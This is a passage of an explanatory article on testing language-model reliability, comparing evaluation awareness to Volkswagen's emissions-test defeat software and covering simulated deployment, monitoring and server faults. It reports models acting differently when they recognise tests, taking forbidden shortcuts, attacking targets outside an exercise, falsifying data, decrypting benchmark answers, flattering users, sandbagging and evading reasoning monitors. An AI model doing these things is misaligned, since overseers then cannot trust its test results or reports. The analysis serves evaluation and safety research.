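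The calculation is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. The prior belief acts like a set of imaginary earlier tests. Suppose a model fails 3 of 10 real tests, and an assessor's prior belief is equivalent to two imaginary failures and two imaginary successes. The updated estimate of the failure rate is (3 + 2) / (10 + 4), or about 36%. Another assessor might start from different imaginary results, and it is hard to say who is right.

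HIP-LLM therefore uses a range of prior beliefs. If the imaginary failures and successes can each number anywhere from one to three, the estimate after 3 failures in 10 tests runs from (3 + 1) / (10 + 4), or 29%, to (3 + 3) / (10 + 4), or 43%. With 300 failures in 1,000 tests, the same prior beliefs give 30.0% to 30.2%. A wide range shows that the estimate still depends on the prior beliefs.

The full method arranges tasks in a hierarchy. Python programming and data science, for example, both belong to coding, which is one part of overall use. The method uses results from each kind of coding task to help estimate the other, which is useful when one has few tests, but it treats coding and reading comprehension as unrelated. An assessor can state a vague belief about each area, such as an accuracy of 80% to 90%, with a confidence equivalent to having seen 30 to 100 tests. The method then weights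 the areas by how often users need them and carries the range of beliefs through to the final result.

The weights can matter far more than the prior beliefs. The GPT-4o scores mentioned earlier come from this study, where the model scored 90.9% on yes-or-no questions about short passages and 55.2% on multiple-choice questions from school reading tests. For a user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, the mix worked out earlier, the overall accuracy is 87%. For a user with the opposite mix, it is 0.1 × 90.9% + 0.9 × 55.2%, or 59%.

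The first user has about a 25% chance (0.87^10) of getting ten correct answers in a row, and the second has about a 0.5% chance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same sets, so its overall accuracy falls only from 89% to 85%. A buyer who knows little about future use has good reason to prefer a model with scores this even.

GPT-4o's low score may not reflect its reading ability. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on the same school tests, so the format of GPT-4o's answers or the way the study scored them could explain it. The arithmetic of the mix is the same either way.

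In a simulation with 1,900 tests, the whole range of prior beliefs moved the central estimate by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on the weights, compared with the 28 points between the two users of GPT-4o. HIP-LLM therefore carefully handles uncertainty about prior beliefs, which is often smaller than uncertainty about the weights. It can also treat the weights as uncertain, but somebody must supply plausible values. In their main experiment, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the weights by the size of each test set, giving 85% to reading and 15% to coding. They stress that these placeholder figures do not describe real use.

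The method also assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. That is reasonable for separate questions, but it excludes effects that build up over long-term use of a chatbot, which OpenAI's trial was poorly suited to detect.

### Estimating how much use is still unseen

Weights can only be assigned to kinds of use that somebody has thought of or observed. A method by the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how much is missing. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 logged conversations into types and finds that 400 of them are each the only one of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation will be of a new type is:

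unseen share ≈ conversations that are the only one of their type / all conversations = 400 / 10,000 = 4%

The reason is that we can treat each conversation in the log as the "next" one and check whether the other 9,999 include its type. For 400 of the 10,000 they don't, so 4% would have been new.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets out a guarantee for this estimate that holds however the types are distributed. With probability 1 − γ, the error for N independent observations is at most:

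1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the margin is about five percentage points, so the unseen share could be anywhere from zero to 9%. With a million conversations, the margin shrinks to half a point. The margin covers the worst case, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

If 4% of use is of types that don't appear in the log, tests drawn from the log will omit those types, just as a reactor test might omit a class of emergency. Without some further argument, such tests can't show that the overall failure rate is below about 4%. Seeing a type once or twice is hardly better than never seeing it, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to the share of use for which the data contain fewer examples than a tester requires.

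The estimated share of unseen cases depends heavily on how the company defines a type. If only identical texts count as the same type, almost every long conversation is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. If types are as broad as "request for advice", the estimate may be close to zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases as separate types raises the estimate. Ideally, conversations of one type would all carry a similar risk of failure, but testers would need to understand the failures to sort conversations that way.

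The estimate also assumes that future conversations come from the same distribution as the logged ones. It can account for rare uses that the log missed, but not for later growth in a use the log already contains. Requests for personal advice were probably not new in April 2025, but they had become much more common, and the update handled them worse.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can avoid part of the problem by testing on questions users have asked. Two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each contain around a million conversations with chatbots. *K-Bench* (2026) describes several benchmarks drawn from them, including WildBench, which consists of 1,024 challenging tasks selected from more than a million conversations. These tasks come from real users, but because only hard ones were selected, they no longer occur in their natural proportions. In Zhao's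 terms, WildBench is therefore closer to debug testing.

RealClawBench tries to keep those proportions. Its 281 tasks come from programmers' real sessions with AI agents, and the best of 14 models solved 65.8% of them. Because it needs an automatic oracle, it includes only tasks whose results a program can check, which narrows its coverage. K-Bench, a test of scientists' requests to AI agents, instead leaves the mix of requests intact and relies on judges to score the answers. For open-ended work, it is hard to build a test that both preserves the full range of use and has an automatic oracle.

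Matching real use is easier for a company with a known group of users. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that built a benchmark for the 12% of its traffic in which its model can call other software. The benchmark matches those requests in subject, number of available tools, stage of the conversation and number of steps. Using the real tools might have changed live systems, so the company compares the commands the model writes with reference answers. *Prosa* (2026) describes a similar test for another specified group, made from real chats in Brazilian Portuguese.

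The largest of these efforts is OpenAI's simulated deployment, in which a new model writes the next reply in old conversations. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast how often a new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways and compared the forecasts with its behaviour after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

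The simulation's forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. For misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right 84% of the time. Among the kinds that OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is close to chance. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, because many of the rates had barely changed.

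One forecast badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search for information. The predicted rate was 1.7 in every 100,000 cases, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own period of service. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how the model's tools behaved. Without those differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Conversations with the old model were therefore a reasonable substitute for conversations with the new one, at least between such similar releases. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a model gains a major new ability.

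The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. It was too small to measure the rarest failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including at least one.

Outsiders have no access to these private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data, a fairly small loss of accuracy given the age of the WildChat conversations. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for misbehaviour involving tool use and long tasks. Two thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had at most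 two user messages, so the sample provides little evidence about long conversations.

A simulation like this could have exposed the flattery in April 2025 if somebody had instructed the grading program to look for it. Williams and colleagues also searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and found that this would have revealed the calculator trick before release. Using real conversations also makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. But the simulation generates only one new reply in each conversation, so it can show that a model flatters someone who is upset, but not what that person does after a month of flattery.

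### Staged release and monitoring

Only real use provides evidence about uses that do not appear in past conversations. Developers can gather this evidence with less risk by releasing a model to a small share of users first and expanding in stages. One per cent of 500 million users is five million people. If each has ten conversations in a week, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will happen about 50 times, and the other 99% of users will not be exposed to it.

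OpenAI's trial was already a first stage of this kind, and the update passed it. Releasing in stages limits the damage from a fault only if somebody recognises the fault before the next stage begins. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, and would add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them. Volunteers can notice things that no existing test measures, as the expert testers did, but people who sign up for early versions are unlikely to represent other users.

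It is easier to add users to a test than to make the test longer. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, or about one every two to three months. A three-month trial of each version would often have ended after the next one was ready. As with Waymo's software, a company that changes its product this often can learn about slow effects only by assuming that successive versions affect people in similar ways.

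Monitoring continues the search for failures after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that uses one AI model to check users' responses to another for signs that the second model did something wrong. The method can find failures that nobody predicted because it uses users' complaints to identify them. It should work well when a model deletes a file but less well when a model flatters users, since people who enjoy flattery don't complain.

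Monitoring can also show whether the forecasts were right. Williams and colleagues apply the same measurements before and after release, so they can spot wrong predictions and look for the causes. Zhao recommends light monitoring between full rounds of testing, with an agreed list of changes that require a new assessment, such as a new system prompt or a new group of users.

Identical copies are an advantage once someone has found a fault. OpenAI could reduce the flattery for all its users with one change to the system prompt on Sunday night, and the restored version replaced every copy within about a day. By contrast, a manufacturer of faulty lamps has to trace and replace each one.

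### Attackers choose their inputs

All these methods assume that inputs arrive with some probability, even if testers know it only roughly. People who try to make a model misbehave choose their inputs for that purpose, and if a developer blocks one trick, they try another. Their inputs therefore depend on the defences, so testers have no fixed operational profile to sample.

If a model always fails on one input in a billion, ordinary users will rarely send that input, and a random test of a million inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it can make every copy fail every time, because the copies are identical, and can publish it for others to use. If one request in 1,000 then uses that input, the failure rate has risen a millionfold without any change to the model.

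Random variation in a model's answers helps attackers too. If a harmful request succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who repeats it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who repeats it 5,000 times has a 99% chance. Attackers can also search for the requests that are most likely to succeed, so the average failure rate matters less to them than the highest rate they can find.

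Zhao therefore separates claims about security from claims about reliability, and recommends testing by people who act as attackers, along with worst-case reasoning. OpenAI's safety tests in April 2025 were mostly of this kind, since they focused on malicious users. They were poorly suited to detecting the flattery, which affected people using ChatGPT in good faith.

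## Volkswagen's diesel software and AI models that recognise a test

A product can change its behaviour when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States in model years 2009 to 2015 with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Many language models can now also tell tests from ordinary use, although their developers may not have intended this.

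### Approving a design and checking the production line

Car regulators have long used two checks. Type approval tests a design. A manufacturer presents one or a few representative vehicles, and if they pass, it may sell every car it builds to that design. Conformity of production tests cars from the production line to make sure the factory keeps building the approved design.

Conformity of production is a form of acceptance sampling. UN Regulation 83, which European countries applied to car emissions, called for a sample of at least three cars. Its sampling plan was very lenient, with an operating characteristic curve that gave a 95% chance of accepting production if 40% of the cars were defective, and a 10% chance if 65% were.

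Evaluating a language model before release resembles type approval, because the developer tests one set of weights and applies the result to every copy. Cars of one design differ slightly, so production checks can detect differences between them, but copies of a model are identical. Type approval also relies on the product behaving the same way in the test as in use. Production checks that repeat the same test can't reveal when it doesn't.

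### How the cars passed

In a laboratory emissions test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. The fixed schedule makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) violation notice of 18 September 2015, Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Steering wheel position helps reveal a test because a car on rollers can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the wheel.

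DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted to using a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests. The violation notice covered about 482,000 cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015), and Volkswagen soon put the worldwide total at about 11 million. In normal driving, the American cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

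The evidence that led to the investigation came from a small study at West Virginia University. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid for it, and Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,000. For their report *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three diesel cars over five routes in California with portable instruments on board. A state laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies those two as Volkswagens:

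| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the laboratory cycle | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car | not tested | at or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit in hills |

Cold engines usually emit more than warm ones. The laboratory cycle includes a cold start, while the road tests began with warm engines, so this difference should have made the road emissions lower.

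If an inspector had tested 80 more Volkswagens on the laboratory cycle, or all 482,000, every car in working order would have passed. Driving one on the road as well was far more informative. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they had tested, which was proper for so small a sample. But once Volkswagen admitted what the software did, the finding applied to every car that ran it, just as the division error Nicely found applied to every Pentium.

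### Road tests and their limits

In response, EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests to look for such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). European officials were already working on adding road tests to type approval. ICCT (2014) combined data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres, and found average nitrogen oxide emissions of about seven times the European limit. Most of the European data came from members of the working group on the new road tests. Since September 2017, new types of car in the European Union have had to pass a road test, although the rules at first allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

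A road test covers only the conditions on its route. The third car in the West Virginia study would have passed on any of the routes without hills. The second Volkswagen averaged six times the emissions limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but stayed below the limit when driven at a steady 120 kilometres an hour on flat stretches. A regulator who tested only on flat motorways might have approved both cars.

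Traffic, weather and slopes also affect emissions, which makes results harder to compare. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that Fiat Chrysler questioned whether road results for its diesels could be compared with those from EPA's laboratory procedures. Testing the same car both ways helps to answer this objection. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder did this with five of the company's vehicles in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*. A difference between the two results still doesn't prove that the software detects tests, because road conditions could have caused it. To find out, engineers have to vary one condition at a time or examine the software.

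### Models that can tell a test from real use

Researchers call a language model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025, using 1,000 records of tests and real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of nine models in that study told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.83. On this scale, used earlier for the sepsis model, 0.5 is guesswork. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the AUROC reached 0.95.

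Other measurements that year counted how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they were being tested. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in some of its tests for deceptive behaviour. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often stated that the scenarios were tests, and the company wrote that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

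Li and colleagues repeated the direct measurement in 2026 with 12 newer models and 746 records. They asked each model up to five questions about a record, such as whether the exchange served a real need or tested the model, and used the share of "test" answers as the model's score for that record. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three big American developers did better than its predecessors. These results show how well models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often they consider the question during a task.

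For that, testers read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, includes Apollo's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's figure rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them.

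Written reasoning that doesn't mention a test is poor evidence that the model has not noticed one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six small to medium-sized models. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts that mentioned a real user with its activity on prompts that mentioned an evaluator, and used the difference as a direction for scoring other prompts. At the best layer in every model, the scores separated real chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal score barely predicted which answers showed one.

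### Nobody need have intended it

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch on purpose, whereas Heidari and colleagues found the internal distinction already present in two models that had only learned to predict text, before any training as assistants. It became clearer when the developers trained the models on example answers. A large part of the internet includes many exam questions and many ordinary conversations, so it is not surprising that a model trained on it can tell them apart. The researchers may have partly measured the difference in style between the two.

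A Volkswagen with the software always changed its settings when it detected a test. A model that recognises a test may carry on as before, behave better, or behave worse. In November 2026 peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line which said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

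| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. The line may also have worked partly as a warning to behave. Still, the fall from 34% to 7% fits the pattern that made Volkswagen's tests misleading. The small change for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret, because the model may behave the same whether or not it is in a test, or it may have recognised the test both times.

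Recognising a test can also distort the measurement of a model's ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

A model that recognises a test might also behave worse in it than in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes they are, the tests overstate the danger. The institute doesn't yet know whether that is the case, and notes that other companies' models have wrongly called real surroundings simulated before taking forbidden actions.

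Developers know more about how often models recognise tests than about how this changes the models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 36% or less for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not report the direction or size of the effect.

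### Why more tests do not help

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its inputs fall into two classes, those it recognises as tests and those it doesn't, like the classes of reactor emergency at Sizewell B. Most inputs in real use are in the second class. If the model recognises every test input, test successes can't put an upper limit on its failure rate in real use, however many there are.

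Testers may do better if some of their tests pass for real use. Suppose that the model fails to recognise a share *r* of N tests, that it fails with probability *q* on unrecognised inputs, and that it never fails when it recognises a test. The chance of seeing no failure is then (1 − r × q)^N. Setting this equal to α, as in the Sizewell B calculation, gives:

confidence bound on q ≈ ln(1/α) / (r × N)

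For 4,600 tests without a failure, at 99% confidence, the bound depends on *r* as follows:

| Share of tests the model does not recognise | Highest failure probability on unrecognised inputs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.1% or less | no limit |

The effective sample size is *r* × N, and testers don't know *r*. If Astra had recognised only the tests that its reasoning mentioned, *r* would be about 59% in Apollo's samples, and the bound would weaken only from one in 1,000 to one in 590. But if it had also recognised nearly all the others without mentioning them, 4,600 successes would be almost no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

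In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. The sampling uncertainty in Astra's rate is small, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.10% to 0.27%. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model showed awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had little time for testing.

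Testers can discard runs in which a model mentions a test, but this misses runs in which it recognises the test without saying so. They can also alter the model's internal activity to suppress that recognition. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes affected safety-relevant behaviour. Suppressing recognition comes closer to disabling Volkswagen's switch, but it requires access to the model's internals and may change other behaviour too.

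### Making tests harder to recognise

A more realistic test raises *r*. OpenAI tried to make its test more realistic by replaying 54,218 of its employees' past programming tasks, using the method described in the previous section. Astra committed serious violations, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 73.

To check how realistic the simulated tasks were, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of task records, one original and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, far less often than in Apollo's samples. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol, compared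 with 53% fewer across all tasks.

Real conversations can also contain clues. Li and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to judge real conversations with Claude as more genuine than those with other companies' models, mainly because of how Claude writes. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the difference. A new model continuing an old conversation may therefore detect that another model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations with models from the same family, and measuring how recognisable each benchmark is alongside its results.

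The most dangerous situations are also among the hardest to stage realistically. A test of whether a model would help with a serious crime needs to make the crime convincing, but testers can't let the model cause real harm.

### Checking real use

Developers can avoid staged tests by examining what a model does in use, as the West Virginia team did with cars. OpenAI now automatically monitors all use in which Astra operates other software. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes monitoring of the company's internal use. It also lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

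A monitor is an oracle that misses some failures. If it catches a share *c* of them, N uses without a confirmed failure give the same bound as before, with *c* in place of *r*. Real use is plentiful, so even a weak monitor can provide useful evidence. If a monitor catches only 1% of failures, a million representative uses without a confirmed failure would put the failure rate at no more than about one in 2,200, at 99% confidence.

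This works only if testers know *c*, which they usually estimate by staging failures. If the monitor never catches a certain kind of failure, *c* is zero for that kind, and no amount of use without a detected failure limits how often it occurs. Models may also become harder to monitor. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow rules about how they write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. When told to underperform in secret, Astra could also evade monitors designed to catch this. A monitor that relies on written reasoning may therefore catch a smaller share of failures in a new model than in the old one.

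Monitoring finds failures only after they reach users, so how soon someone looks matters. The West Virginia team published its road results in May 2014, when the oldest affected Volkswagens in the US were already about five years old.

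## Faulty servers and finished outputs: where sampling from a lot still works

Copies of a model behave identically only if the machines that run them calculate identically. In April 2024 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. In a reply quoted by Willison (2024), Anthropic employee Jason Clinton wrote that tens of thousands of identical servers were loading the same unchanging file and running the same software, and that the company could see no place "where drift could happen".

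In August 2025 users complained again, and this time they were right. For several weeks, the quality of Claude's answers depended partly on which server produced them.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that overlapped. It explains that the company runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each of which needs its own software adjustments.

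The first was in the routing of requests. Anthropic was preparing some servers for very long inputs, of up to a million words or parts of words. From 5 August the routing system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to these servers by mistake, and users got worse answers. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its workload across servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

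The second fault was a wrong setting introduced on 25 August on servers with Google chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a word that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September but did not publish the share of requests affected.

The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. Before choosing each word, Claude's software lists the most probable candidates. It used a fast approximate method to do this, and the compiler fault sometimes made that method return a completely wrong list. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the fault. In late August engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The fault affected Claude Haiku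 3.5 and possibly some requests to two other models, and Anthropic again did not say what share of requests was affected. It appeared only with certain configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

### Why the existing tests missed them

Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks and safety tests, and tried them on a small group of users first. These checks didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. Anthropic says it also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

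An average can hide a fault of this kind. Suppose Claude answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly on the right servers and 80% on the wrong ones (both accuracies are invented). If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. A score from 1,000 questions has a standard error of nearly one point, so a change that small would go unnoticed. For the drop to equal two standard errors, testers would need more than a million questions before the change and as many after it. If they compared the two groups of servers directly, 400 questions on each would show a gap of about ten points, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

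Dodge and Romig advised sampling every layer of a lot whose layers differ in quality. For servers, a layer is a group of machines with the same chip and settings, since these tend to share faults. Once testers have found a wrong setting on one server with a Google chip, testing a hundred more with that setting adds little.

Testers also have to send their questions the way customers do. The servers for long inputs may have worked well on the requests they were meant for, so an engineer who connected to one directly and gave it a long document might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. A much smaller test, comparing the approximate list of candidates with an exact one, might have caught the compiler fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes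 a software developer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised at the apparent lack of such tests.

A patchy decline can also come from changes to the product. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code complained again, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three such changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a programming error kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An instruction to write briefly also reduced scores on one evaluation by 3%. The servers were working properly, so testing them one by one would have found no fault. Testers can distinguish server faults from other causes by sending the same inputs to different servers and different inputs to the same server.

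### Small differences between healthy copies

Even when nothing is broken, a model can give different answers to the same prompt at a temperature of zero, the setting at which it always picks the most probable word. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and then 101. The number of requests a chip processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a calculation. When two candidate words are almost equally probable, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

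Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes similar variation across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. This variation doesn't make one copy better than another. The batch a request runs in is part of its input, so testers should vary the batch instead of looking for defective servers. Operators can also remove the effect by using serving software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, such as the software described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

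Copies can also differ in how precisely they store numbers. Companies often save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits. Du, Khan and colleagues (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026) studied a milder change, between two 16-bit formats that round differently. They recalculated the last step more precisely whenever the leading candidates for the next token were close. On one type of chip, this raised the share of exactly matching outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, so the change of format must have altered at least that share of outputs. The remedy stopped working with batches of eight or more, and with an 8-bit format.

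Answers can differ without being worse. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a check in which researchers asked four chatbots the same fixed questions, using three accounts for each. The standard deviation of accuracy between accounts ranged from 0.26 to 1.83 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This suggests that accuracy ordinarily varies little between accounts, but three accounts are too few to find a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

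### Hosts that run the same weights differently

Differences between companies can be much larger. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can offer the model as a service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 29 such hosts offered at least one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The hosts differed less in price than in speed, maximum input length and error reporting.

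*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. Eleven of the services gave a detectably different distribution of answers. Possible causes include compression and deliberate changes by the host. The paper's statistical test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time with only about ten answers per prompt, but it doesn't measure whether the altered answers are worse.

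Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, measures quality more directly. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it sends 4,000 fixed requests to each host and compares the responses with those from its own service. One measure is how well the host agrees with Moonshot about *when* the model should call a tool, such as a search engine. The other is how many of those calls have a valid format. These are some of the results for one Kimi model in November 2025:

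| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% |
| Chutes | at least 80% | 97% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

Because the model's output is partly random, repeated runs on Moonshot's own service matched only 84% of the time on average, so Moonshot treats any score above 80% as acceptable. Checking when a service makes tool calls catches different faults from checking whether the calls are valid. Every tool call from Groq's service was valid, but the service often differed from Moonshot's in when it made them.

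vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer traced the causes of such a gap while running the same model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The first attempt produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service, mainly because vLLM left out a marker at the end of the prompt that opens the model's turn to reply. Two smaller faults garbled parts of the conversation history and rejected calls with slightly unusual labels. After corrections, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Some calls were still invalid because the model tried to use tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents with an extra filter.

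Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many other odd results to hosts using the wrong settings for randomness. Its newer tests include math problems with long answers, because these reveal compression damage that short questions miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers.

Moonshot's procedure closely resembles factory inspection. The hosts are the units, the fixed requests are the gauge, and a defect belongs to the host whatever its customers ask. But a customer normally uses one host, so an average over a random sample of hosts would be of little use. The customer should repeat the test, since a host can change its software at any time. Half of Moonshot's requests are public, so a host could tune its service to them, as Volkswagen tuned its cars to the laboratory emissions test. Passing shows only that the host runs the model much as Moonshot does. To estimate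 how often the model will fail in a particular business, the customer still needs inputs from that business.

The test conditions have to be the same for every host. Anthropic found that a model's score on 227 programming problems rose by 1.54 percentage points when the test computer had five times as much memory.

### Processors that miscalculate

Some defects affect only a single machine. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild and colleagues at Google described processor cores that occasionally give wrong results without warning. They found a few such cores per several thousand machines. One core consistently made a mistake when encrypting data and a matching mistake when decrypting it, so a test on that core alone seemed to succeed, but no other machine could decrypt its output.

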